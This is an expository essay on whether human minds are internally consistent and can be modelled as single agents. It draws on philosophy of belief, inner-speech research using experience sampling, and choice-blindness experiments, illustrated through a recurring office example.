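# Is a human mind consistent with itself, and can it be modelled as one agent?

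## What it would mean for a mind to be consistent

People usually explain one another as single agents who act on what they believe and want. Philosophers and psychologists dispute how accurate this is, because a person's beliefs, wishes, words and actions do not always fit together, and because much of what moves a person happens outside awareness. Suppose Ruth works in an accounts office with a colleague named Daniel. She tells herself that she trusts him, but she rechecks every sheet he hands her. Friends who notice might call her inconsistent, and they could mean at least four different things.

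They could mean that she holds contradictory beliefs, believing both that Daniel's figures are reliable and that they are not. Two beliefs contradict each other when they cannot both be true, whatever she says or does about either.

Or they could mean that her account of her reasons is false. When a friend asks why she rechecks, Ruth answers that the auditors are strict this year. Suppose the auditors have nothing to do with it, and she began after Daniel botched an invoice in March, an episode she has forgotten. Psychologists call her answer confabulation, a false account of one's own reasons given without intending to deceive. Ruth can confabulate without holding contradictory beliefs about Daniel.

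Another complaint is that Ruth's behaviour departs from what she avows, meaning what she sincerely states, aloud or silently. She says that Daniel is reliable, yet she rechecks his work. Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), they expect a belief to show up both in what a person sincerely asserts and in what she sets out to do, given her desires. Ruth's words and actions don't seem to match. But people also check things that they fully believe. In an example that *Belief* borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone genuinely believes that a ladder is stable but still tests it before climbing, because so much depends on it. Ruth could likewise trust Daniel and still recheck his work if one wrong figure could ruin her firm. The complaint is strong only if she accepts equally important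 work from everyone else without checking it. Even then, she may believe that Daniel is reliable and check because of something else, or she may never have believed it, in which case her avowal is wrong. Philosophers divide in the same way over Capgras delusion, in which a patient insists that an impostor has replaced a relative and yet may go on living with the "impostor". Some of them deny that the patient believes what he says.

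Finally, Ruth's preferences might be inconsistent with each other. On Friday afternoon she can recheck Daniel's figures, write her own report or go home. She would rather recheck than write, rather write than go home, and rather go home than recheck. Each preference is consistent on its own, but no ranking contains all three. A function *u* that gave higher numbers to preferred options would have to satisfy *u*(recheck) > *u*(write) > *u*(home) > *u*(recheck), and no numbers do. She can have these preferences without believing or reporting anything false.

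### Inner speech and the unconscious

What Ruth tells herself is inner speech, or inner monologue, the experience of speaking silently to oneself in words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) describes it as a mental phenomenon that is tied to a natural language, such as English or American Sign Language, and is often available to introspection. Talking to oneself out loud is called private speech.

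How much the silent sentence "I trust Daniel" reveals depends on how inner speech relates to thought. Inner speech may express a separate thought, aid thinking (by holding a number in memory, for instance), or be thinking itself, and philosophers can combine these views. Peter Carruthers holds that beliefs and judgements are always unconscious, so inner speech gives only indirect evidence of them. Ruth would then learn that she trusts Daniel roughly as a friend would, by interpreting what she says alongside everything else she notices herself doing, and she could be wrong, as a friend could. Critics such as Johannes Roessler think this makes people's knowledge of their own minds too indirect. On his account, knowing what one is thinking is a case of knowing what one is doing, and people don't need to observe themselves to know that.

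Another, simpler problem is that "I trust Daniel" doesn't specify what Ruth trusts about him. Similarly, Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez-Manrique point out that "Jane's cup is full" doesn't specify in what sense the cup is Jane's or what it is full of. If Ruth means that she trusts Daniel's honesty, she can recheck his arithmetic without contradicting what she said.

"Unconscious" describes mental states or processes that affect a person without the person being aware of them. "Subconscious" is the everyday word for the same thing. Writers use "unconscious" in at least three senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

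- Some processing never reaches awareness. Kihlstrom (2018), in *Unconscious Cognition*, describes automatic processes as inaccessible to awareness under any circumstances, so that people can know of them only by inference. In judging how far away an object is, for example, people take its size into account by a rule that they do not notice themselves applying. Whatever makes a column of figures look wrong to Ruth before she has added it up may be of this sort.
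- Some attitudes merely go unnoticed at the moment. Nearly all of a person's beliefs are in this condition nearly all of the time: a man may think plaid ties hideous for years and have the thought only when he sees one. William James made a similar observation about feelings, which a person can have without attending to them. Ruth may be uneasy whenever Daniel's name appears in her inbox, and would say so if a friend asked.
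- Some wishes, according to psychoanalysts, stay out of awareness because the person resists them. Freud (1912), in *A note on the unconscious in psycho-analysis*, called ideas that can return to mind at any moment "preconscious", and kept "unconscious" proper for ideas that cannot, however strong they become. Ruth might want Daniel to fail and be unable to admit it even to herself.

The difference between hidden processing and a repressed wish lies in what stands in the way. Kam (2023), in *Psychoanalytic contributions in distinguishing willful ignorance and rational knowledge avoidance*, follows the psychologist Simon Boag here: the obstacle to awareness is unmotivated in the "cognitive" unconscious and motivated in the "dynamic" one. So the discovery that people judge distance by a rule they cannot observe would lend no support at all to the idea that Ruth secretly wishes Daniel harm.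 (Freud also listed three senses of the word, but his are different: whatever is latent, whatever a person keeps from consciousness, and a whole mental system with laws of its own.)

### Four claims in the idea of a unified agent

A unified agent is a mind with one set of beliefs, one ordering of preferences, one centre of control, and reports that represent the whole mind. Anyone who treats Ruth as a unified agent therefore makes these four claims about her.

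The claim that she has one set of beliefs implies that they are all "always on", as Egan puts it in *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021), meaning that any information that guides one piece of her belief-governed behaviour guides every piece of it. Egan's *Seeing and believing* (2008) describes a further idealization common among philosophers, that this single body of belief is consistent and deductively closed, so that it contains everything that follows from it. Singleness and consistency are separate, since a single list of beliefs could contain a contradiction and two separate lists could each be free of one.

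She has one ordering of preferences when a single utility function represents all her choices, scoring outcomes by how desirable she finds them. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, lists the usual conditions. Completeness requires that she can compare any two options. Transitivity rules out circular preferences like the one on Friday afternoon. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third prospect, at the same odds, never reverses her preference between them. Continuity requires that if she ranks three options best, middle and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one.

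The claim that a mind has one centre is about both experience and control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) illustrates unity of experience with a driver at a red light who sees protesters crossing, feels the warm steering wheel and hears a song on the radio. There is something it is like for her to have all these experiences together, which philosophers call phenomenal unity. Her experiences have access unity if their contents are available to the same systems, so that she can report any of them or use it in reasoning. Subject unity requires only that the experiences belong to one subject. Philosophers sometimes treat a loss of access unity as evidence that phenomenal unity is lost too, but one could dispute that inference. Whether one centre controls what the body does is a separate question.

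The remaining claim is that Ruth's self-reports speak for the whole of her. Frankish's *Mind and Supermind* suggests how this can be read as a claim about commitment rather than accuracy. He distinguishes a lower level of mind, made up of non-conscious beliefs that come in degrees, from an upper level of conscious, all-or-nothing beliefs that a person actively adopts. On his view, someone who says "I believe he is reliable" is committing herself to an upper-level belief, and she speaks with authority because the commitment is sincere, not because she reliably detects what she believes. Ruth's rechecking would then show tension between two levels of one mind. Frankish prefers this kind of explanation of self-deception and weakness of will to those that appeal to subagents, parts of a mind with their own aims or beliefs.

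Each of the four claims can fail while the others hold. Ruth might rely on Daniel's figures in meetings but doubt them at her desk, want accurate accounts throughout, and truthfully say that she goes back and forth about him, in which case only the claim about beliefs fails. If she correctly describes her circular preferences on Friday, only the claim about ordering fails. It is harder to picture the one-centre claim failing by itself, but the idea is not incoherent, because two streams of experience in one body might share every belief and preference, so that a report from either would be true of both. Only the claim about self-reports would fail if she had a settled low opinion of Daniel, acted on it steadily, and sincerely described herself as trusting.

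The charge that "the mind is not unified" is therefore vague until someone says which claim has failed. The four complaints against Ruth do not cover every claim on the list, since none of them is about the unity of her experience.

The philosophers who began this dispute were not all arguing about the same claim either. In the *Republic*, Plato divided the soul into reason, spirit and appetite. His argument was about motives and control. He said that a thirsty man may refuse to drink, and that no single thing could pull him towards the cup and away from it at once. Descartes wrote in 1641 that he could find no parts in himself as a thinking thing and apprehended himself "to be clearly one and entire". He concluded that the mind is not material, because anything material has parts. Hume's principles left him with only "a bundle of different perceptions", but he admitted in an appendix that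 there was something he could not reconcile with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may have been how strongly consciousness appears to be more than a bundle.

### Who relies on the assumption

People often explain each other's behaviour by assuming that it follows from beliefs and desires. If a neighbour boards up her windows and stocks provisions, an observer can make sense of this by supposing that she believes a hurricane may be coming. Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance, in which one predicts what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them.

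Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, makes the assumption exact. The theorist represents Ruth by the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) that she has not ruled out, and she believes whatever is true in all of them. If *P* and "if *P* then *Q*" are both true in every world in the set, so is *Q*. Ruth therefore believes every consequence of her beliefs, however remote. Theorists who use the model know that no actual person does this.

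Decision theorists replace the set of worlds with credences, degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and add a utility function. Ruth can then trust Daniel and still have good reason to check his work. Suppose she gives a sheet of his a 98% chance of being right, an undetected error would reduce her utility by 1,000 units, and a check would reduce it by 10 and always find the error. Leaving the sheet alone has an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units, more than the 10 lost by checking, so she should check. But if we model her as one agent, the same 0.02 must also account for what she says about Daniel and what she does with his sheets when nobody is watching. Economists take on the same requirement when they describe a person by a single pair of credence and utility functions.

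People also reason in this way about artificial systems. A player facing a chess program may predict its moves by supposing it wants to protect its queen. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would count as having beliefs if treating it as having them were the simple and accurate way to predict its behaviour. But such a description settles little about how the machine works inside. In another of Dennett's examples, a program almost always tries to get its queen out early, although its code contains no instruction to do so and nothing that quickly implies one.

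### Inconsistency and lack of access

A person can fail to use or report information she has without contradicting herself. Egan gives the example of Lucille, who cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but answers "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it was Gretl. She has the information but cannot recall it in response to an open question. Nothing in the case suggests that she also believes the child had some other name.

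Another of Egan's examples is harder to classify. A man is watching a film at home when the power goes out, so he goes upstairs to check his email. When the computer does not turn on, he slaps his forehead. He knew that the power was out and that computers need electricity, but he did not use this knowledge. The slap counts against explaining his deliberate walk upstairs by a belief that the computer would probably work, which would contradict what he knew. If he had really held that belief, he would have had some reason to suspect that the computer was broken, but he drops his plan at once and feels foolish.

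The same caution applies to processes that people cannot report. Kihlstrom observes that people can generally describe the salient features of an object even when they cannot say how they combined those features into a judgement. If Ruth says "that column looks wrong and I can't tell you why", her report is true, although it omits the process behind her judgement. That process contradicts her report only if she asserts something that the process makes false. She might say that the column looked wrong because the total was suspiciously round, when the roundness made no difference. Or she might say that she went by the figures alone, when Daniel's name at the top of the sheet had also swayed her. Many real explanations don't make clear whether they are meant to be complete. "I went by the figures" may or may not mean "only by the figures", and an investigator has to settle that before marking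 it false.

Even when a person's beliefs don't contradict each other, lack of access to them is a problem for modelling the mind as one agent. Lucille's beliefs about the film may be perfectly consistent, but she can't always access them. She can't answer when asked the youngest child's name, but confidently says yes when asked whether it was Gretl. No single credence for "the youngest child's name was Gretl" explains both responses.

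## How often people have an inner monologue and what it contains

Estimates of how much people talk to themselves vary widely. The philosopher Langland-Hassan cites studies that put inner speech at up to 80% of waking life. Heavey and Hurlburt (2008), in *The phenomena of inner experience*, sampled ten random moments from each of 30 people and found inner speech in about a quarter of the moments. The difference matters for learning what a person believes from what she tells herself, since a monologue that runs all day would leave out much less than one that comes and goes.

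### Sampling moments of experience

Heavey and Hurlburt used descriptive experience sampling (DES), which Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013) describe in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking*. A participant carries a beeper that sounds at random during an ordinary day. When it sounds, she notes what she was experiencing in the instant before. She collects about six moments a day. Within 24 hours, interviewers go through each one with her and try to help her separate what she experienced from what she assumes she must have experienced. Most people have had little practice at telling the two apart, so she repeats the process, typically over three to eight days. Afterwards the investigators write a description of each moment and classify it as inner speech, mental imagery, feeling or something else.

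The interviewers avoid asking a participant whether she was talking to herself. Hurlburt and his colleagues think that looking for inner speech would lead people to report more of it than they experienced.

Hurlburt and colleagues' first interviews suggest how a questionnaire, which records only a person's first answer, could mislead. A new participant may report that she was "saying to herself" that something was so. When the interviewer asks about the saying, she can't describe it. She changes her answer to "thinking that", then to what she might have been thinking, and ends up not knowing what the experience was like. Hurlburt and colleagues take this as weak evidence that there were no words. In everyday English, "I said to myself that it was getting late" may mean only that the speaker noticed the time.

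Some of the inner speech Hurlburt and his colleagues collected was very plain. Angela, driving near campus, had just spotted a Thai restaurant and was saying "Thai food!" to herself. Ellen was watching a police show and silently yelling at someone to turn the sirens off. Brian was repeating "I don't want to go" while he worked out what to tell a friend who was about to ring. People make their inner speech sound more reflective when they describe it in general. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Relations among questionnaire and experience sampling measures of inner speech*, mention a study in which 380 students listed what they typically say to themselves. The students mostly listed remarks about themselves, including their emotions, relationships and looks, and most often used inner speech to plan, remember and motivate themselves. These findings may not conflict, because Hurlburt and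 his colleagues picked their examples for being simple.

### Questionnaires against the beeper

*Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics* (Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues, 2022) compared questionnaires with DES in the same participants. Across the kinds of experience studied, questionnaires gave frequencies two to four times as high as DES did, and the researchers called the two sets of estimates "irreconcilably discrepant".

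Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl (2024), in *Comparing incomparables*, replied that the methods measure different things. On one of the questionnaires, the Self-Talk Scale, which Brinthaupt helped to develop, people report how often they talk to themselves when particular things happen. The beeper samples average days, whether or not those things happen. Suppose Ruth talks to herself whenever she checks figures, which takes up two of her sixteen waking hours, and hardly ever otherwise. She can truthfully answer "very often" to a question about checking, but she will be talking to herself at only about one beep in eight.

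This seems right about the Self-Talk Scale but less convincing about the other questionnaire, which asks people directly what portion of their inner experience is in inner speech. That is very nearly what the beeper measures. Brinthaupt and colleagues doubt that people answer with a true proportion, because in an earlier study the average answers for five kinds of experience ranged from 35% to 69%, adding up to far more than 100%. But accurate answers can add up to more than 100%, because the kinds overlap. Ellen, for example, was hearing the sirens, watching the flashing lights and yelling inwardly all at once.

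Their doubts about DES itself are harder to dismiss. Participants may describe a moment up to a day after it happened, with interviewers guiding what they recall. They may also leave out details that nobody asks about. In an experiment by Uttl and Kisinger, people who had watched videos of car accidents rarely mentioned that the road was dry, but almost always answered correctly when asked. The samples in the 2022 comparison were also very small. Hurlburt and his colleagues found almost no correlation between people's questionnaire scores for inner speech and their sampled inner speech, but with 12 participants a correlation of zero is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.57 to +0.57. People probably overestimate how much of the day they spend talking to themselves, but samples this small can't show by how much.

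Alderson-Day and Fernyhough ran a larger study without the interviews, in which an app alerted 51 students at random times twice a day for two weeks. At the start, the students rated how well descriptions of inner speech applied to them in general. At each alert, they rated how well four similar statements described that moment. The table shows how the initial general ratings correlated with the ratings at the alerts, and with the general ratings that 36 of the students gave again at the end.

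| Kind of inner speech | General rating and sampled moments | General rating, start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Condensed (shorter than speech aloud) | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Containing other people's voices | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Dialogic (a back-and-forth conversation) | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Evaluative (judging or motivating oneself) | 0.03 | 0.42 |

Students who described their inner speech as condensed tended to report condensed speech at the alerts. But how much they said they evaluated themselves gave no indication of how much they reported doing it when the phone went off. (The correlation for dialogue was too weak to pass the study's threshold for significance.)

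The correlation of only 0.03 may be partly due to how evaluative speech was measured. The general ratings of it were not very stable over two weeks, so they were unlikely to correlate strongly with anything else. The ratings at the alerts also used a single statement about evaluating one's behaviour, whereas the general ratings used several about judging and motivating oneself. Still, evaluative speech was the kind that the students most strongly endorsed in general, with an average of 19.5 out of 24, and the one that fell furthest at the alerts, to the equivalent of 12.1. The fall alone proves little, because someone who does it once a day can still truthfully say "I evaluate myself in inner speech". The near-zero correlation is more troubling. Two weeks of rating particular moments also did not noticeably change what the students said about themselves in general.

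These results are evidence against the claim that a person's reports represent her whole mind, because her own inner speech should be among the easiest things for her to report.

### Condensed speech, dialogue and thought without words

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky explained the forms of inner speech by its origin in conversation. Adults first guide a small child by talking with her, then she guides herself by talking aloud, and eventually this private speech becomes silent. Vygotsky thought that the speech also changed along the way, whereas John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, had thought that it only got quieter. People already know what they are talking to themselves about, so they can leave the topic out, and sentences shrink into something like notes. Words also pick up private associations. In an example from Alderson-Day and Fernyhough's review *Inner Speech* (2015),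 someone who says "interview" to herself may mean her worry, her hopes and her need to prepare, as well as the appointment.

Fernyhough has since proposed that inner speech is normally condensed and expands into full conversation when a person is under stress or facing something difficult. The evidence is mixed. In *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool*, Fernyhough and Borghi (2023) admit that DES studies have not always strongly supported condensed speech, even though the students' general descriptions and sampled moments agreed best on it. There is some evidence that private speech and inner speech are linked. Children who talked to themselves more while solving a planning puzzle also tended to mix up similar-sounding words more in a memory test, which suggests that they were rehearsing the words silently.

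If inner speech began as conversation, we should expect it to take more than one side. In an earlier questionnaire study, 75–80% of participants said that their inner speech had dialogic or evaluative features. Suppose Ruth picks up one of Daniel's sheets and thinks:

> He's never got the payroll wrong. But this isn't payroll, and he was in a hurry. Fine, check it.

Ruth's first two sentences support opposite answers, but they don't contradict each other. Even if she had said "It's right" and then "No, it isn't", she might not have believed both. People say things to themselves to try them out, and Brian's "I don't want to go" was at least partly a rehearsal. Plato has Socrates define thought as the soul's silent conversation with itself, which requires only one soul. Ruth's inner argument would be evidence of contradictory beliefs if she kept relying on both answers after the argument ended,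 for example by signing off the sheet as correct while setting money aside to cover an error in it.

Fernyhough and Borghi ask why people talk to themselves. If language is for passing on information, it isn't obvious what a person could gain by telling herself something she must already know. Their answer is that people also use language to direct behaviour, including their own. Failures of access suggest that inner dialogue is also partly a way of bringing together information that a person has but isn't using, which may make her more consistent. The man who went upstairs to check his email during a power cut already knew that the power was out, and saying so to himself might have saved him the trip.

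Some thoughts seem to come without words or images. Hurlburt calls this unsymbolized thinking, and it turns up in about 22% of DES samples. One participant was wondering whether her friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck. She was sure of what she was wondering, but experienced no words and pictured neither vehicle.

### People who report little inner speech

If people can think without words, some may hardly use inner speech. For *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) drew on a pool of 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about how they think. They recruited 46 who scored low on inner speech and 47 who scored high, and gave both groups four tasks.

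The two groups differed on two of the tasks. In a memory test, participants saw five words one after another and typed them in order. When the words neither sounded nor looked alike, the high group put 4.19 of the five in the right place on average, and the low group 3.69. In the other, participants judged whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. For pairs with matching spellings, such as "sock" and "clock", the high group was right 92% of the time and the low group 84%. The low group was not reliably slower.

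The two groups did not differ on the other two tasks. In one, participants alternated between adding 3 to a number and subtracting 3 from the next. In one condition, nothing on the screen reminded them which they had just done. In the other task, they judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. People generally take longer to tell apart two different dogs than a dog and a cat, and the researchers wondered whether silently naming the animals contributed to this delay. The delay was equally long in both groups.

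In the memory and rhyming tasks, the low group's disadvantage disappeared among participants who said they had talked aloud. That would make sense if speech helps whether it is silent or audible. But the participants chose for themselves whether to talk, and Nedergaard and Lupyan urge caution because their samples were too small to test the result well.

Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the name *anendophasia* for a lack of inner speech. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepted that the groups had performed differently but objected that this does not show that anyone has no inner speech at all. The objection seems fair, since many people in the low-scoring group reported having some, as Nedergaard and Lupyan point out. Their data make it hard to dismiss the low scores as careless answers, but they acknowledge that a general difference in introspection or conscientiousness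 might explain part of the result.

Hurlburt then criticised both sides in a 2026 commentary, *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*. Psychologists establish the validity of a measure partly by showing that it predicts other things, such as scores on a rhyming test. Hurlburt argues that anendophasia is an experience (or the lack of one) rather than a theoretical construct, and that the goal of DES is fidelity, meaning a faithful description of the experience. If he is right, scores on a rhyming test cannot establish whether someone lacks inner speech.

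But it would be hard to settle this with DES too. Suppose someone has inner speech 2% of the time. Eight days with six beeps each give 48 samples, and the chance that none of them includes inner speech is 0.98^48, or about 38%. An investigator could describe all 48 moments perfectly and still wrongly conclude that she never has inner speech.

People in the low group may produce inner speech without experiencing it. Nedergaard and Lupyan say their measurements cannot rule this out, and one of their results is weak evidence for it. People remember lists of similar-sounding words, such as "taut" and "caught", less well than other lists, presumably because they store the words partly by sound. Nedergaard and Lupyan expected this effect to be smaller in the low group. The low group's average score fell from 3.69 to 3.02 on such lists, and the high group's fell from 4.19 to 3.43. The difference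 between these drops was not significant, so the low group seems to have used the words' sounds too. But some of them were talking aloud, and a larger study might have found a difference.

### Whether inner speech is thinking or a product of it

If inner speech is thinking itself, Ruth's "this isn't payroll" is part of working out what to do, but if it only expresses a separate thought, she has already worked it out. *Talking to Ourselves* points out that current models of how the brain handles speech are still largely based on the second view. In these models, language turns wordless concepts into sounds and back again, so the models would need revising if people think in a natural language such as English.

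Jaekl's experience is weak evidence for the second view. In *I Didn't Know My Mind Was So Strange Until I Started Listening*, an account of trying DES with Hurlburt, he felt that "the words were somehow coming to mind" without his putting them together. But he was watching his thoughts at the time, and people might feel the same about thoughts that consist of words.

Experiments that make it hard for people to talk to themselves are more informative. People who have to repeat the days of the week aloud remember words less well, whereas tapping out a pattern mainly disrupts memory for places and shapes. Repeating words also makes people worse at switching between addition and subtraction when they have no cue for which comes next. So inner speech sometimes contributes to thinking rather than just commenting on it. But in Nedergaard and Lupyan's study, the group that reported little inner speech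 switched as well as the group that reported more. Apparently, many people use silent words to keep track of what they are doing, while others manage just as well without being aware of any.

This makes it hard to believe that all thinking is conscious inner speech. A defender of the first view can say that wordless thoughts are inner speech too, produced in the same way but without the experience of sound or of speaking. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique have suggested this about unsymbolized thinking. It would keep the idea that people think in language, but much of that language would be unconscious, and the monologue Ruth notices would still be only part of her thinking.

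Either way, what Ruth doesn't say to herself reveals very little, because she could distrust Daniel for days without putting it into words. Suppose she talks to herself in a quarter of her waking moments and expresses the distrust in one in a hundred of those. The chance of catching it at any one beep is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025, so all 48 beeps would miss it about 89% of the time.

The things she does say to herself are better evidence, provided we know what she was doing when she said them. If the beeper catches her in the middle of "I trust Daniel", she may have been concluding that she trusts him, practising what to tell her manager, or talking herself out of checking his sheet again. An interviewer can ask her which it was. We should be less confident in a general remark such as "I'm always telling myself to trust him", because the students' descriptions of their evaluative speech matched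 the moments they reported so poorly. Even a perfect record of her inner speech would not establish whether she acts for the reasons she gives herself.

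## How accurately people report the reasons for their choices

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have no special access to the causes of their own choices. In their view, a person asked why she did something works out a plausible cause, much as a bystander would, and can be confident but wrong. Later experiments support this for some influences on choice, but people know more about other influences than most decision scientists expected.

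### The stocking experiment

Nisbett and Wilson laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row at a suburban shopping centre and asked passers-by which pair was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, people mentioned things like the knit. Nobody brought up position, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

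The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes a similar result with supposed job applicants. People's judgments of an applicant's flexibility changed greatly when they heard that the applicant had spilled coffee during the interview, but they were unaware of this effect.

The argument from these cases has four premises.

1. Something influenced people's choices and judgements. Identical stockings give nobody a reason to prefer the pair on the right, so position must have had an effect.
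2. People did not report this influence, and they denied it when someone suggested it.
3. The causes that people gave for their own behaviour closely matched the causes that outside observers guessed.
4. The best explanation of the match is that both groups were doing the same thing, namely applying common beliefs about why people act as they do.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves by applying such beliefs, without any direct access to the real causes. They limited this claim to causes and thought people could know their attitudes and current sensations with "near certainty". On their view, Ruth could know that she is uneasy about Daniel's figures and still be wrong about what made her uneasy.

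The first two premises are about a group, so it is hard to say who was wrong. Suppose 40 in every 100 people chose the pair on the right, and only 25 would have if position had no effect. Position then made the difference for about 15 of those 40, and the other 25 might have chosen the same pair anyway. Some of the people who denied that position affected them could have been right, though it would be odd if all of them were. The reasons people gave are easier to fault, because no real difference in the knit can explain a choice between identical stockings.

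The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because people may agree on a reason when it is obvious and true. If a man and a passer-by both say that he bought an umbrella because it was raining, their agreement doesn't show that he had to guess. Agreement is better evidence of shared guesswork when both are wrong in the same way, as when neither shoppers nor onlookers realise that an item's position affected the choice.

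If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people can confabulate without anything being wrong with their minds. A person who is asked for a reason may never have noticed the real cause, or may have forgotten it. A plausible cause comes to mind, and because it doesn't feel like a guess, she gives it as her reason. (Michael Gazzaniga proposed a related idea, the "interpreter", after studying split-brain patients.) The same process gives a true answer whenever the plausible cause happens to be the real one. When Ruth says that she rechecks Daniel's sheets because the auditors are strict, she may be using the same general knowledge of offices that a colleague who had never discussed it with her would use to explain it. If the auditors had been stricter and there had been no botched invoice, the same answer would have been correct.

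### Whether the experiment tests introspection

*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) objects to the usual reading of the stocking experiment. It argues that sceptics about introspection have made two mistakes, one of which is to expect introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a decision process, when its proper target is the process itself. A shopper might feel each pair, find that the last one seems softest and choose it. If she reports those steps correctly, her introspection has succeeded, even if the last pair seemed softest only because of its position.

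The other alleged mistake is to confuse introspection with reasoning or remembering. Philosophers usually use "introspection" only for learning about one's current or very recent mental states. When an interviewer asks a shopper what caused a choice she has already made, she has to remember and reason, and her answer may be wrong because she reasons badly.

This objection seems fair against conclusions that philosophers have drawn about introspection, but it does less to support the claim that a person's reports represent her whole mind. Someone who asks Ruth why she rechecks wants to know what makes her do it, so if she gives the wrong cause, she will mislead him whether she reached her answer by introspection or by reasoning. The objection also leaves open whether people can describe the decision process itself. The stocking experiment can't settle that, because Nisbett and Wilson had no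 independent record of how each shopper decided.

### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues found a way to catch people giving false reasons for their choices. They showed people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People reported only 13% of these swaps at the time. In most of the other cases, they explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

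Johansson and his colleagues called this choice blindness. An explanation given after a swap can be demonstrably false. If someone says she chose a face for its smile, and the face she chose wasn't smiling, the smile was not her reason. (An answer like "she looks kind" is harder to fault, because it might be true of both faces.)

One possible explanation is that people forget which option they chose. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, tested this with 88 people, who rated how sympathetic they found 20 faces from 1 to 10. Participants then saw ten of their ratings again, three of which the researchers had moved by three points, and wrote down reasons for them. They objected to 40.5% of the altered ratings. Later the researchers told them that some ratings had been changed, without saying which, and asked them to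 recall the originals.

Participants gave the altered rating as their own in only about 3% of cases, and in 84.5% they came within one point of their original rating. They recalled the original exactly in 43% of the cases where they had accepted a false rating and 52% of the cases where they had objected, a difference that was not statistically significant. So most people who defended a false rating could still give something close to the real one a few minutes later, though Sagana and colleagues acknowledge that they may have judged the face afresh rather than remembered their rating. In either case, the false rating had shifted their answers slightly towards it but had not replaced their opinion.

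People's expectations of the experimenter also affect whether they report a swap. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, ran a computer version with 77 students and swapped the faces on the 7th, 10th and 14th of 15 trials. After the 8th, some students saw a fake Windows error and went for help. An actor posing as a researcher either fixed the problem confidently or said he lacked the skills to fix it. At the next swap, 44% of students who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the groups no longer differed significantly. In two further experiments, hints of incompetence before the task began also raised reporting at the first swap.

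The actor may have made students more willing to say that something was wrong, or more likely to conclude that the computer had made the mistake and they hadn't. He did not make the faces easier to tell apart. Marchant and colleagues compare this to a threshold: a swap produces a noisy signal of error, and a person reports the swap only if the signal is strong enough. Someone who trusts the experimenter needs a stronger signal. In the second and third experiments, the students and online participants who expected incompetence also reported slightly more swaps that had not happened, which fits a lower threshold.

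### Swaps that people notice but do not report

The 13% in 2005 counts only what people reported, and they may have noticed more. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In the first, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs and picked the one in each pair that they thought had been judged more beautiful in a competition. On eight trials, the computer then displayed the photograph they had rejected. They looked at it for five seconds, while a camera measured their pupils, and then explained their choice. At the end, the researchers told participants about the swaps and asked them to find the swapped photographs on a sheet showing all the pairs.

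The second experiment had 23 participants and used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as many earlier studies had done.

| Share of swaps | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Reported at the time | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Identified afterwards | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| Reported or identified | 92.1% | 71.7% |
| Neither | 7.0% | 26.1% |

(A few trials with ambiguous remarks account for the remainder.)

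With photographs, people later identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported during the experiment. Ten of the 41 people reported no swaps during the experiment but later identified as many as everyone else. The first swap is the most like the situation in 2005, because people had not yet seen any others. Only 10 of the 41 reported it at the time, but 31 identified it afterwards.

Someone who identifies a swap afterwards may not have noticed it when it happened. Once they know there were swaps, they might look at a pair and reason that they would never have chosen the gloomy picture. But 30 of the 41 people mentioned wrong pictures before the researchers revealed anything, when asked only whether they had noticed something special about the experiment. So most of them had noticed that some pictures were wrong, though we can't be sure which swaps each person caught.

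The results for faces are harder to read because people found the faces so difficult to remember. They later picked out only 52.7% of the swaps that they had complained about at the time, so the test on the sheet must also have missed some that they had noticed silently. We can make a rough correction. Suppose that people later identify 52.7% of the swaps they noticed, and that they pick out swaps they missed at the same rate as they wrongly accused unswapped pairs, which was 8.7%. They identified 29.4% of the unreported swaps. If *x* is the share of those that they had noticed, then

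0.527*x* + 0.087(1 − *x*) = 0.294,

which gives *x* ≈ 0.47. The same calculation for the colour photographs gives about 0.96. These figures are only as good as the assumptions, but they suggest that people missed hardly any of the swapped photographs and perhaps half of the swapped faces they didn't report.

Pupils widen when people are surprised, and in both experiments they widened more at swapped pictures than at unswapped ones, even when people didn't report the swap. Grassi and colleagues could use pupil size to tell, better than chance, whether a picture had been swapped (65.5% of trials with photographs were classified correctly), but not whether the person had reported the swap.

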